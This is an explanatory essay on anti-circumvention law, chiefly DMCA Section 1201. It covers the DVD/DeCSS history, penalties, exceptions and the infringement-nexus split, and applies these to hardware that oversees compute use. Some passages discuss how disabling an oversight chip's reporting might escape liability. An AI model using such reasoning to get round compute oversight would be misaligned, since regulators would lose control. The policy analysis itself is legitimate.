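# Anti-circumvention law: legal backing for technical locks, from copyright to computation oversight

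## What is an anti-circumvention law, and why would a lock need one?

Anti-circumvention laws make it illegal to bypass a technical lock on a digital work or device, or to supply others with the means to do so. The best known is Section 1201 of the United States copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Most other countries have a counterpart, because two 1996 treaties require their members to protect such locks by law. The statutes call the lock a technological measure. Examples include encryption, password checks and signed firmware, which is built-in software that a device will run only if it carries the maker's digital signature. Circumvention means bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing the measure without the authority of the rightsholder, usually the copyright owner. Trafficking means making, importing, offering or supplying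 tools or services for circumvention, and it is a separate offence from using them.

The strictest anti-circumvention laws make it illegal to bypass a lock, whatever the person does afterward. This is unusual, and the reasons have to do with how the locks work.

### A locked disc and its player

The film DVD is the standard example. In the mid-1990s the large film studios wanted to sell films on digital discs but feared copying, because a digital copy, unlike a copy of a videotape, loses no quality. In 1996 they adopted an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). The trial judge Lewis Kaplan (2000) recounted in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* that two electronics makers, Matsushita and Toshiba, had presented the scheme to the studios.

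CSS scrambles the film file using a mathematical formula and a set of keys, which are strings of ones and zeros. A licensed player uses the formula and its own keys to unscramble the film during playback, but it gives the viewer no way to save the unscrambled file. *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the same dispute, describes the contracts with manufacturers. They received the keys for an administrative fee, and had to keep the keys secret and prevent the film's data from passing to a recording device inside a computer.

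So a DVD player will not do some things its owner may want, including some that have little to do with copying. In *The Public Domain*, the law professor James Boyle (2008) explains that the licence required every player to carry a region code, and a disc coded for China would not play on an American machine. The studios could also stop viewers from fast-forwarding through the commercials.

Lawyers divide technological measures into access controls and copy controls, the terms used in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study*. An access control limits who may read, play or run a work, as a password on a subscription database does. A copy control limits what a person who already has access may do with the work. For example, a music recorder that plays any disc but will not make a copy of a copy contains a copy control. CSS does both, because a disc will not play without a key and the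 players that have keys do not copy discs. In American law, Section 1201 forbids trafficking in tools for bypassing either kind of control, but it forbids the user's own act of bypassing only for access controls.

### One bypass serves everyone

Encryption ordinarily keeps a message from an outsider who lacks the key. A DVD lock is harder to make secure because the customer takes home both the scrambled film and, inside the player, the formula and keys that unscramble it. The studio has to let the customer watch the film but not copy it, on a machine the customer can take apart and study for as long as he likes.

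In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, did roughly that. He and two people he knew only over the internet took apart a licensed player program for Windows, extracted the keys and wrote a program called DeCSS, which unscrambles the film on a DVD and saves it as an ordinary file of practically the same quality. Hundreds of manufacturers had CSS licences, and taking apart one player was enough to defeat the system. Johansen testified that he had wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system for which no licensed player then existed. Within months hundreds of websites offered DeCSS. The studios demanded in writing that many of them remove it, and some refused.

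Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues turned this experience into a general argument in their 2002 paper *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They assumed that some users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, that users will copy what they can copy and find interesting, and that fast connections link users. If these assumptions hold, someone will copy any popular work despite its lock, and the copy will reach everyone who wants it. They used "darknet" for all the channels through which such copies spread, from file-sharing services to discs passed between friends. They called a system weak if a break on one machine works on every other machine of its class ("break once, break everywhere"), and used CSS as their example. In a strong system, an attacker has to start afresh on each machine.

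After someone breaks a lock, both the tool that broke it and the unlocked work can spread. A film has to be unlocked only once, because plain copies can then circulate among people who don't have the tool. A design that forces attackers to start over on every machine therefore hinders the tool but does much less to contain the film. When a lock governs what a machine does, there is no unlocked copy to share, so every owner who wants to remove the lock must obtain a bypass and apply it. That gives enforcers more people to catch and more transactions to interrupt.

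Makers can sometimes repair a broken lock by sending out new software, but locks in hardware are harder to repair. Biddle and colleagues considered a proposal to build detectors for hidden copyright marks into audio and video cards. They expected attackers to defeat the hardware within days of its release, though buyers would keep it for years.

Johansen and his supporters argued that commercial pirates had never needed DeCSS, because a pirate can duplicate a disc exactly, scrambling included, and any licensed player will play the duplicate. If they were right, CSS hindered customers who wanted to use their own discs in their own way more than it hindered pirates, who had the most to gain from copying.

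### What a law can add

Even if some expert will always get through a lock, a law can make it risky to spread the tools for doing so. It can seldom prevent the first bypass, because the person responsible may work at home, unobserved, perhaps in a country with no such law. But a bypass matters little until somebody publishes it, hosts it, advertises it or builds it into a product, and people who do those things have to make themselves findable.

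Kaplan explained the point by comparing piracy to epidemics. A book pirate once needed a printing press, and the copyright owner could trace the copies back to the press and shut it down, as a town closes a poisoned well. A decryption program spreads more like a contagious disease. Everyone who receives it can pass on a perfect copy, so finding the original author achieves nothing. Nor do the "infected" seek treatment, as sick people do, because the program does them no harm. He concluded that the law had good reason to restrict the supply of such tools, and compared the ban to laws against possessing burglars' tools. But if removing the first source accomplishes nothing, an order against one website does not accomplish much either when hundreds of others already carry the program. The comparison better supports acting early, before the tool is widespread.

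The fight over shared music files offers some evidence on when legal pressure works. It rested on ordinary copyright law but involved the same problem of stopping something from spreading. Around 1998, large collections of music sat on central servers, often at universities and companies. Letters from rightsholders, and a few lawsuits, drove these collections out of the mainstream. Napster, launched in 1999, left the files on its users' own computers but kept a central index of them, which became the legal target. As court orders shrank what the index could show, users left. Gnutella, a later network, had no centre, but a tiny fraction of its machines supplied most of the files, and their owners were not anonymous.

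Biddle and colleagues concluded from this history that the details of a lock's design may matter less than how fast people can share. Even a sophisticated lock is useless if all interested users can share instantly, while even a weak one works very well if people share only within isolated circles of friends. Most real cases fall somewhere between, and there a law that slows sharing makes the lock more effective. DeCSS shows how far such a law can fall short. The DMCA in principle made developing such a tool a crime, yet DeCSS spread by website, newsgroup and T-shirt. It was small and free, with no central index and no company selling it.

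Companies are easier to hold to the law than anonymous individuals. Boyle argues that before 1998 an American manufacturer could have worked out how CSS functioned and sold a player that ignored region codes, much as other firms sell generic cartridges for a well-known razor. The DMCA put that business at risk, and a manufacturer has an address and assets that a court can reach. Biddle and his colleagues likewise thought that goods sold to corporations were less exposed to the darknet, since corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. They confined their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people.

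That limit matters for oversight hardware, meaning chips, firmware or enclosures that report on or restrict how computing power is used, on behalf of a regulator or a treaty body. Like the owner of a DVD player, the owner of such a machine would have both the lock and everything needed to study it. This raises the question of whether a law should protect the lock, even if most owners turn out to be companies that a regulator can identify.

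### Rule, lock, and law about the lock

A film on a DVD has three layers of protection. Copyright, the underlying rule, forbids making and selling copies without permission. CSS, the lock, makes copying difficult even when copyright allows it. The anti-circumvention law forbids breaking the lock and supplying the means to break it.

Boyle explains the difference with a story about farmers whose fields are already protected by the law of trespass. When barbed wire becomes cheap, they fence in their land together with the public roads that cross it. The legislature could leave the law as it is, so that cutting a fence is lawful unless the cutter is also trespassing, or it could forbid fences across public roads. Instead it makes cutting any barbed wire a crime, even across a public road, and outlaws wire cutters. The story is a polemic, and Boyle grants that supporters of the DMCA find the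 comparison with a public road ludicrous. They see a film as private property that viewers may use only as the owner permits.

The road in the story stands for fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of a work without permission, such as quoting it in a review or showing an extract in class. *Unbalanced Interests*, Michael Weinberg's report on the American system of exemptions, gives two cases that show what the third layer changes. A bootlegger who copies a locked DVD and sells the copies infringes copyright and also breaks the law on circumvention, so the third layer adds a second, nearly redundant claim. A professor who wants to show film clips in a media studies class doesn't infringe copyright, but she has to break the lock to copy the clips, and that can be a violation by itself. Most complaints about Section 1201 stem from cases like hers, where the circumvention law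 is the only one at issue.

### From digital recorders to the DMCA, 1992–1998

Congress first tried the idea on music, in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, codified in govinfo's *Title 17*, the copyright title of the United States Code. The Act barred anyone from making, importing or distributing a digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. Under that system, a recorder can copy a disc bought in a shop but marks the result as a copy, and other recorders that detect the mark will not copy it again. The Act also banned devices and services whose primary purpose or effect was to circumvent the system, but it did not ban users from bypassing it themselves. Rightsholders also received a royalty, which for recorders was two per cent of the price at which the maker or importer sold them.

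The 1992 Act required manufacturers to install a lock and outlawed tools for defeating it. Later copyright laws mostly kept the ban on tools and dropped the requirement to install a lock. A regime for oversight hardware would probably need both, so it would resemble the little-used 1992 model more closely than the DMCA.

American communications law already punished the sale of equipment for unauthorised decoding of satellite television with up to five years in prison, and the United Kingdom had legislated in 1988 against devices for defeating copy protection. A federal task force, the Working Group, cited both as precedents in its 1995 White Paper on copyright and computer networks, *Intellectual Property and the NII* (National Information Infrastructure, the official name for the emerging networks). The task force argued that law alone could not protect works that were so easy to copy, and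 that locks would not be effective without law because technology can defeat whatever protection technology provides. It claimed that a ban would reduce the risk of broken locks, but accepted that some risk would remain.

The White Paper included a draft bill whose clause on circumvention was already numbered 1201. The draft was milder than what followed. It covered devices and services but not the user's own act of circumvention, and it applied only to locks that prevent or inhibit copyright infringement. Its criminal penalties did not extend to circumvention, so an injured rightsholder would have had to sue. The Working Group answered the objection that the ban would destroy fair use by arguing that fair use had never obliged owners to provide access; if it had, cinemas could not charge for admission. It added that the ban would not cover a device intended and used mainly for lawful purposes,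 because the draft referred to circumvention without the authority of the copyright owner "or the law".

Congress held hearings on the proposal in 1995 and 1996 without passing it. In December 1996 the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted two treaties that require adequate legal protection against circumvention, and the matter returned to Congress as an international obligation. By then the studios had chosen CSS, and the first DVDs went on sale in the United States in early 1997. The DMCA followed in 1998. According to the Second Circuit, Congress meant it to combat piracy before anyone had copied the work. The DMCA kept the 1995 draft's ban on tools and added a ban on the act of bypassing an access control. Its definition of circumvention drops the draft's words "or the law" and refers only to the authority of the copyright owner.

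## What does Section 1201 forbid, and with what penalties?

Section 1201 contains three main bans, and Sections 1203 and 1204 set the penalties. All three sections are in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, the official text of Chapter 12 of the copyright title.

| | Access control | Copy control |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing it oneself | Illegal under (a)(1)(A) | Not illegal under Section 1201 |
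| Trafficking in tools or services | Illegal under (a)(2) | Illegal under (b)(1) |

### The act and the tools

Section 1201(a)(1)(A) forbids anyone to circumvent a measure that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title". "This title" is the copyright title, so the lock has to guard a work that is still in copyright. Breaking the encryption on a public-domain text, such as a Shakespeare play, does not violate the section. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Intellectual Property Crimes*, a 2013 manual for federal prosecutors, adds that the owner need not have registered the copyright. As worded, the ban requires neither copying nor an intention to copy, so a person who gets past an access control without authority violates it even if they then only read the work.

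Congress delayed the ban on circumvention until two years after the DMCA's enactment, but it did not delay the bans on trafficking. Distributing DeCSS, a 1999 program that unlocked DVDs, was therefore illegal in the United States about a year before the DMCA made using it illegal.

Under (a)(2), nobody may "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a technology, product, service, device or component that meets any one of three tests:

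- its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent an access control;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that; or
- the person markets it for that use, or knows that a partner does.

The first test depends on what the tool does, regardless of its author's motive. In the DeCSS case, Judge Kaplan called the authors' wish to play films on Linux immaterial because the program's only function was to defeat the scrambling. The marketing test can make an otherwise lawful product illegal. A device that writes data to memory chips has many uses, but (a)(2) covers it if a seller advertises it as a way to bypass a console's signature check.

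These tests are much stricter than the older rule on copying equipment. In the 1984 Sony video recorder case, the Supreme Court held that selling such equipment does not make the seller liable for customers' infringements if the equipment is merely capable of substantial lawful use. That capability is no defence under Section 1201. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one offending feature in a larger product is enough to violate the section.

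Kaplan held that a person traffics in a tool by making it available, knowing what it is, so that others can acquire it. A supplier can therefore break the ban by offering a free download. Posting a link can also break it, if the person who posts it knows that it leads to the tool, knows that the tool is unlawful, and intends to spread it.

It is less clear whether writing a tool and never sharing it breaks the law. The word "manufacture" seems to cover it. But Kaplan read the closing words "or otherwise traffic in" as shaping the meaning of "offer" and "provide", and a defendant could argue that they shape "manufacture" too.

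Section 1201(b)(1) applies the same three tests to tools that defeat copy controls, meaning measures that effectively protect "a right of a copyright owner" by preventing or limiting the exercise of exclusive rights such as copying or public performance. The Senate committee that reported the bill thought it unnecessary to also ban users from bypassing these controls themselves, since copyright law already forbade infringement. In 2002, a California federal court gave a second reason in the *Elcom* prosecution, which concerned a program that unlocked electronic books. It said Congress left out such a ban to preserve fair use for people who had acquired a work lawfully.

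The concession helps users less than it appears to. A film student may bypass a pure copy control to make fair use of a clip, but nobody may sell or give her a program for doing it. If she can write one herself, it is unclear whether doing so counts as prohibited "manufacture". And many locks, like the one on DVDs, control both access and copying, so bypassing them violates (a)(1)(A) anyway.

### How weak a lock can be

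For access controls, the statute defines circumvention to include descrambling or decrypting a work "without the authority of the copyright owner". Buying a product does not give the buyer that authority. In *321 Studios* (2004), a case about DVD-copying software, a California federal court held that buying a disc gives the buyer permission to watch it but not to decrypt it.

Courts disagree about whether opening a lock in the ordinary way, but without permission, counts as circumvention. Most of the decisions that the U.S. Department of Justice collects hold that logging in with someone else's valid password does not, because the password system worked as designed. Two California courts held the opposite, at least for people who hand out passwords or software licence keys. The disagreement could matter for signed firmware, because someone who obtains the maker's signing key can produce firmware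 that passes the check. Under the majority's reasoning, this might not be circumvention.

A measure "effectively" controls access to a work if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to reach the work. This definition sets no minimum strength, so even an easily guessed password meets it.

Courts have always rejected defendants' argument that a lock everybody can break is not effective. In *321 Studios*, the court treated the DVD scrambling system as an effective measure even though its keys were widely available online. Another court said in 2009 that it was "of no moment" that someone had already cracked the system. Kaplan explained in the DeCSS case that if "effectively" meant "successfully", the law would protect only locks that nobody can break, which need no protection. The Ninth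 Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires only that a measure provide "some degree of control" over access.

The definition does exclude measures that do not restrict access to the work. In 2005 an Illinois court considered a marker in font files showing whether a document may embed the font. The court held that the marker did not control access, because it was not encrypted and software could read it without a password. A Michigan court reached a similar result in 2006 for a feature that told a software company who was using its program, because the feature did not keep anyone out of the code. In *Lexmark* (2004) the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a check that stopped a printer's programs from running with a rival's cartridges. Anyone could still read the programs' code, so the court found that the check did not control access to it.

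Under these cases, switching off an oversight chip's reporting might not be circumvention if the chip only logs what it computes and sends the log to a regulator. Such a chip looks more like the Michigan feature than a DVD lock. The chip's maker would have a better claim if it encrypted the reporting firmware, but that claim would rest on access to the firmware's code.

### Lawsuits and damages

Under Section 1203, "any person injured" by a violation may sue in federal court, so the plaintiff need not be the copyright owner. The court can order the defendant to stop, but it may not impose a prior restraint on speech or the press. It can impound devices while the case is pending and, if it finds a violation, can have the devices altered or destroyed. It may also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees.

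The plaintiff can choose either actual losses plus any of the violator's profits not already counted in them, or statutory damages. Statutory damages require no proof of loss and range from $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". A single bypass at home therefore costs at most $2,500 in statutory damages, while a seller of 1,000 devices faces between $200,000 and $2.5 million. The section does not specify how to count a free file on a website, which could be one offer or as many products as there are downloads, so the judge has considerable discretion.

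The court can triple the award against someone who violates the section again within three years of losing a case. It can reduce the award, even to nothing, for a violator who proves that they neither knew nor had reason to know they were breaking the law. For a non-profit library, archive, educational institution or public broadcaster that proves the same, the court must cancel the damages.

### The crime

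The criminal offence in Section 1204 is narrower than the bans. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant violated Section 1201 wilfully and "for purposes of commercial advantage or private financial gain". A first offence carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $500,000, or both. The limits for any later offence are ten years and $1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that general sentencing law also permits a fine of twice the gain or loss. The government has five years to bring a charge. It can't charge non-profit libraries, archives, educational institutions or public broadcasters.

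Chapter 12 does not define "wilfully" or "commercial advantage", and the manual refers prosecutors to the law of criminal copyright infringement for both. It treats wilfulness as harder to prove than knowledge, which requires only that the defendant knew what he was doing. But prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone infringed a copyright or intended to.

The gain requirement exempts most hobbyists from criminal liability. A programmer in the United States who wrote something like DeCSS and gave it away, expecting nothing in return, would violate (a)(2) and could lose a lawsuit, but would not commit a crime under Section 1204. The criminal provisions would therefore be of little use to a regulator worried about the spread of free tools released anonymously.

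### Seven permanent exceptions

Subsections (d) to (j) list conduct that Congress exempted permanently. They differ in which of the bans they lift.

| Subsection | Conduct | Bans it lifts |
|---|---|---|
| (d) | A non-profit library, archive or educational institution examines a work to decide whether to acquire it | The act only |
| (e) | Authorised investigation, protection, information security or intelligence work by American governments and their contractors | All three |
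| (f) | Reverse engineering to make computer programs work together | All three, on conditions |
| (g) | Encryption research | The act and access-control tools |
| (h) | Including a component in a product that keeps minors from material online | The act and access-control tools, at the court's discretion |
| (i) | Disabling the undisclosed collection of personal data | The act only |
| (j) | Security testing | The act and access-control tools |

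Separately, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, but these lift only the ban on the act.

The exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing matter most to programmers and researchers, and each applies only if several conditions are all met.

Suppose a programmer wants her program to exchange data with a locked one. To use the reverse engineering exception, she needs a lawful right to use a copy of the locked program. She may then bypass the lock, but only to identify the elements that an independently created program needs to work with other programs. Those elements must not already have been readily available to her, and her analysis must not infringe copyright. She may build tools for this purpose and share them and her findings with others, but only to enable programs to work together.

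Because the exception covers only computer programs, it doesn't help someone who unlocks a film. Kaplan also refused to apply it to the people who had posted DeCSS. They had taken the program from another website and done no reverse engineering, and in his view only the person who does that work may share the results. DeCSS also ran on Windows, which weakened the claim that it was meant to serve Linux.

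In 2005 the Eighth Circuit, an appeals court in the Midwest, refused the exception to programmers who had built a substitute for Battle.net, an online service for computer games. The trial court had found that they built it to avoid the service's access restrictions. The Sixth Circuit was more favorable to Lexmark's rival. The rival's cartridge chip contained an exact copy of a Lexmark program, but it also contained other working programs, which the court accepted as independently created.

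The exemption for encryption research has a longer list of conditions. The researcher must be looking for flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works, in order to advance knowledge or develop encryption products. She must have obtained her copy of the published work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission before the bypass, and the bypass must be necessary for the research. She must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the federal computer fraud statute.

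Even then, a court must also weigh how the researcher spread her findings, whether she is studying, employed or trained in the field, and whether and when she notified the copyright owner. The last two factors count against an amateur who publishes first and notifies the owner later. The researcher may build a tool but may give it only to collaborators or to someone checking her results, so the exception doesn't cover posting working code for every reader of a paper. The U.S. Department of Justice called the exception "quite complex" and found that defendants had seldom relied on it in reported cases.

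Security testing is allowed mainly on condition of consent from the owner or operator of the computer, system or network. The tester must be accessing it solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. A researcher who buys a device can presumably authorise herself to test it, but not the maker's servers that it connects to. The testing must not infringe copyright or violate other law. The court then considers whether the tester used the results solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared them directly with the developer, and whether she handled them in a way that does not help infringers. These factors do not clearly cover a tester who warns the public about a flaw because the developer ignored her.

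Section 1201 lifts the ban in (a)(2) for tools made solely for security testing, provided that the tool "does not otherwise violate section (a)(2)". Taken literally, this proviso nearly cancels the exemption. A court would probably read it more leniently, as excluding tools that also serve some other forbidden purpose, but this is not certain.

Neither research exception applies to (b)(1), which bans tools for defeating copy controls. If a lock controls both access and copying, a researcher who meets every condition for studying it may still be liable for sharing the program she used.

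### What makers have to build

Under subsection (c)(3), makers of consumer electronics, telecommunications and computing products need not design them to respond to any particular measure, as long as the products do not otherwise break the trafficking bans. A maker may therefore build a recorder that ignores a "do not copy" marker in a broadcast. If the broadcast is encrypted, the maker may sell a recorder that cannot play it, but may not build in a decoder without permission.

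Subsection (k) makes one exception, for analogue video recorders. From eighteen months after enactment, nobody could make, import or sell most types of recorder in the United States unless the machines conformed to a scheme called automatic gain control copy control. A conforming recorder either detects the scheme's signal on a protected tape and does not record, or makes a recording that plays back visibly distorted. The rule exempted professional and second-hand machines. Some formats had to comply only after sales reached a threshold, which for Beta recorders was 1,000 sold in the United States in a year.

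In return, Congress limited where copyright owners may use the scheme. They may use it on rented or purchased tapes and on pay-per-view programmes. On subscription channels they may block only copies of copies, so a viewer can still record a programme once. They may not use it on free broadcasts. A maker who sells a non-conforming recorder violates (b)(1), and a copyright owner who breaks these limits is liable for the same statutory damages as for an act of circumvention.

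A law that required oversight functions in chips could likewise penalise a regulator or manufacturer that used the mandatory hardware to restrict more than the law allowed.

### Four people and one locked device

Suppose a company sells a home router that runs only firmware carrying the company's digital signature. The company also encrypts the firmware, so nobody can read the code without getting past the lock. The router's owner defeats the lock to install her own software, using a program that a second person wrote. A third person offers the program as a free download, and a fourth sells it for $30 a copy. All four live in the United States, and no exception applies.

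| Person | Ban broken | Civil exposure (Section 1203) | Criminal exposure (Section 1204) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | (a)(1)(A), by bypassing the lock | An injunction, and actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for the one act | None, if she acts for herself and gains nothing |
| Author | (a)(2), by making and providing the tool | An injunction, and actual losses and profits or $200 to $2,500 per product or offer | None if he gives it away and gains nothing; the same as the seller's if he acts wilfully and for gain |
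| Host | (a)(2), by offering and providing it | The same as the author's | None if the hosting brings no gain; the same as the seller's if it is wilful and for gain |
| Seller | (a)(2), by offering, providing and marketing it | The same, with each copy sold likely to count as a product | If wilful, up to five years and $500,000; up to ten years and $1 million for a later offence |

Small changes in the facts move people between the columns. If the seller pays the author a share of each sale, the author is acting for gain too. If the host carries advertising, a prosecutor could argue that the traffic brings him a commercial advantage. If the author tried the program on his own router, he also violated (a)(1)(A). If the owner pays a repair shop to do the job, the shop is supplying a circumvention service, which (a)(2) treats the same way as a device.

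The author's best defence is reverse engineering. He would have to show that he wrote the program solely so that independently created software could work with the router's own programs. On Kaplan's reading, the host could not use that defence, because he did none of the reverse engineering. A temporary exemption for router owners would protect only the owner, who could then open the lock, although the other three still could not lawfully supply the tool.

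All of this assumes the lock controls access to the firmware's code. If the company had left the code readable and checked signatures only to decide what the router would run, all four could cite *Lexmark* and argue that they had bypassed no access control. They could also argue that the owner made no infringing copies. Whether that helps depends on the court, because the Federal Circuit has required a link between the bypass and copyright infringement and the Ninth Circuit has refused to.

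## Must a bypass be tied to copyright infringement to be illegal?

Section 1201(a) bans bypassing an access control and supplying tools to do so, and neither ban mentions copyright infringement. American appeals courts disagree about whether the bans nevertheless require a link between the bypass and an actual or likely infringement, which lawyers call an infringement nexus.

Whether a bypass had to be tied to infringement hardly mattered in the early DVD cases, because a program that turns a locked film into an ordinary file makes copying easier, even if it has other uses. The question began to matter when manufacturers used the law against rivals who sold parts for garage doors and printers. Jeweler (2004), in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*, a report for Congress, treated these suits as a separate category because the parties were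 fighting over the market for physical goods.

### Garage doors and toner cartridges

Chamberlain sold garage door openers that used a "rolling code". The remote control sends a different signal each time, so a burglar can't record a signal and replay it later. Remotes sometimes fall out of step with the opener, so Chamberlain let two signals in quick succession resynchronise them. Skylink, a competitor, sold a universal remote that exploited this feature. It sent three fixed codes in a row, and either the first one opened the door or the other two made the opener resynchronise and open. Chamberlain sued under the ban on circumvention tools. It argued that the opener ran on a copyrighted program, that the rolling code controlled access to the program, and that Skylink's remote bypassed the rolling code.

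The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled for Skylink in August 2004. In *Federal Circuit on the DMCA*, the law professor Orin Kerr highlighted the court's central conclusion that Section 1201 "prohibits only forms of access that bear a reasonable relationship to the protections" of copyright law. Chamberlain had not alleged that anyone copied its program and could not explain how opening a garage door would help anyone do so.

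The court also held that the DMCA creates new grounds of liability but no new property right (Patently-O, *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies*, 2004). A plaintiff suing under Section 1201 must therefore prove that the defendant lacked permission, the court held, whereas in an ordinary copyright suit, a defendant who relies on the owner's permission must prove that he had it. Chamberlain had sold its openers without telling buyers which remotes they could use, so it failed on this point too.

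Much of the court's reasoning concerned what would happen if Chamberlain won. A homeowner who replaced a lost remote would break the law every time she opened her own garage. Any manufacturer could put a little copyrighted software in a product, add trivial encryption and control whose spare parts worked with the product. The court admitted that its "rule of reason" might create some uncertainty, but called it the only meaningful reading of the statute. It applied the rule again in 2005, to a repair firm that had bypassed the password protecting the maintenance software in a rival's data storage machines. The court found that the firm might have broken a contract, but that the bypass had too little connection with copyright.

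Two months after the garage door ruling, the Sixth Circuit decided *Lexmark* on different grounds. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on the condition that buyers used them once and returned them. The printer exchanged an authentication sequence with a chip on the cartridge and would not work if the check failed. Static Control worked out the sequence and sold a substitute chip to firms that refilled cartridges. A trial judge had ordered Static Control to stop. As Jeweler recounts, the judge considered the sequence exactly the type of measure Congress meant to protect, and treated the right to control access as separate from the rights copyright gives.

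The Sixth Circuit overturned the order. One of the two programs behind the lock estimated how much toner was left. The court found it so short and so constrained by its function that copyright probably did not protect it, in which case the lock did not guard a protected work. The other program, which ran the printer, was copyrighted, but anyone who bought a printer could read it from the printer's memory without encountering the lock. The court compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. It added that Lexmark might well lose toner sales, but said this "is not the sort of market or value that copyright law protects".

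Other courts have since reasoned that a lock does not control access to a work if people can reach the work without passing the lock. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit considered software for oil drilling data that worked only with a USB key plugged into the laptop. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), a Massachusetts federal court ruling on music scraping, explains that the defendant had opened the database with an ordinary open-source program and never encountered the key. The Fifth Circuit therefore held that the key did not control access.

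A maker can avoid the result in *Lexmark* by blocking direct access to its code. If the printer's memory had been encrypted, Static Control's winning argument would have been much weaker. Gilbert Merritt, one of the three judges, wrote separately because he feared that companies would block that access or add a more creative program, and then sue again. He wanted plaintiffs to have to prove that the defendant's purpose was piracy, but the other two judges did not adopt that requirement.

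### A program that plays a game

The Ninth Circuit rejected the requirement of a nexus with infringement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). Blizzard runs *World of Warcraft*, an online game in which players advance partly by repeating tasks. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels for its owner. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs, and Blizzard enforced the ban with Warden, software that scanned the memory of a player's computer before the player could connect and periodically during play. If Warden found a forbidden program, Blizzard could refuse or cut the connection. MDY designed Glider to avoid detection.

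The court first decided that Glider's users did not infringe copyright by using it. They broke their contract with Blizzard, but their promise not to use such programs did not concern copying or any other right that copyright reserves to the owner. MDY still lost on the circumvention claim, although the Federal Circuit's approach would have given it a strong defence.

To reach that result, the court considered the game's parts separately. A buyer already had the game's code on her own disk and could call up its individual images and sounds without connecting to Blizzard, so, as in *Lexmark*, Warden did not control access to those. But a player could experience moving through the live game world only while connected. The court treated that experience as a copyrighted work in its own right and held that Warden controlled access to it. MDY had therefore trafficked in a tool for bypassing an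 access control.

Warden resembles oversight hardware more closely than a DVD lock does, because it inspects the user's machine and reports to someone else. It counted as an access control because Blizzard's server made access to the live game depend on Warden's reports.

The Ninth Circuit refused to require a nexus with infringement mainly because of the statute's wording. Section 1201(a) protects locks on "a work protected under this title", while the ban on tools for defeating copy controls protects "a right of a copyright owner". The court inferred that Congress had deliberately tied only the second to infringement. It also pointed to the statute's examples of circumvention, such as descrambling and decrypting. A person can do either without infringing copyright, so it makes little sense to read a ban on those acts as a ban on infringement. In the court's view, the Federal Circuit had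 let policy override the text.

The Ninth Circuit has the better argument on the wording. Congress knew how to limit a ban to infringement, since the 1995 draft had done so, and the final text of Section 1201(a) contains no such limit. The Federal Circuit's strongest textual point was another clause, which says that nothing in Section 1201 affects defences to copyright infringement, including fair use. That clause would protect very little if a maker could defeat fair use by adding a lock. But the Second Circuit had already read it narrowly in its 2001 DVD ruling, as preserving defences only for people sued for infringement. On that reading, whether unlocking a work is legal doesn't depend on what the person does with it afterwards.

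### What depends on the nexus

If a bypass can be illegal without a nexus to infringement, Section 1201 protects not just copyright but whatever a maker chooses to lock, provided that some copyrighted work is behind the lock. Almost every product with a processor contains a copyrighted program, so that condition is easy to meet. The maker can then use the lock to control repairs or spare parts, or to enforce a contract, as Blizzard did.

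Jeweler compares this with the law before 1998. The game company Accolade had reverse engineered Sega's console software to learn how to make games for the console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use, partly because it gave the public a wider choice of games. Jeweler warns that such reverse engineering might violate the DMCA even when copyright law allows it. A company that had to bypass an access control to do the same today would need either the statute's narrow exception for reverse engineering or a court that required a nexus to infringement.

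Requiring a nexus to infringement would help some people far more than others. It would help homeowners and independent repairers, who have no interest in copying the maker's program. DeCSS would probably still be illegal, because it produces a file that anyone can copy. The case of a professor who unlocks a film to show a lawful clip is less clear. She infringes nothing, but neither the Federal Circuit nor the Ninth Circuit decided whether fair use excuses circumvention. The seller of her software would have a further problem, because the software works equally well for pirates.

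The Ninth Circuit left manufacturers' rivals one possible defence by saying it would consider how antitrust law limits Section 1201 when a defendant raised the issue. In 2003, the law professor Dan Burk had proposed a broader doctrine of "anticircumvention misuse", which would let courts refuse to enforce the anti-circumvention right when a company used it for purposes beyond those Congress intended.

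Where a plaintiff sues therefore matters. The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds the federal courts of California, where many technology companies are based. The Federal Circuit's ruling carries less weight than its reasoning might suggest, because in copyright matters that court applies the law of the regional circuit the case came from. In *Chamberlain* it was predicting how the Seventh Circuit would rule, and the Seventh Circuit is free to disagree. The Supreme Court has not interpreted the provision, as Saylor noted in August 2026. A regulator that wanted to use Section 1201 against people who disable oversight hardware would prefer the Ninth Circuit's view, since those people would rarely want to copy the firmware.

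### Free speech

A ban that applies even without infringement affects people who want to unlock a work to quote, criticise or study it. Publishing an unlocking tool can also be a form of speech. Two groups of litigants have asked appeals courts to strike the law down under the First Amendment.

Eric Corley, the defendant in the DVD case, had published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* since 1984. In November 1999 he posted an article about how the DVD scrambling had been defeated, and a copy of the program DeCSS, on the magazine's website. He testified that his readers wanted evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight film studios sued him in January 2000. After a trial without a jury, Judge Kaplan ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001.

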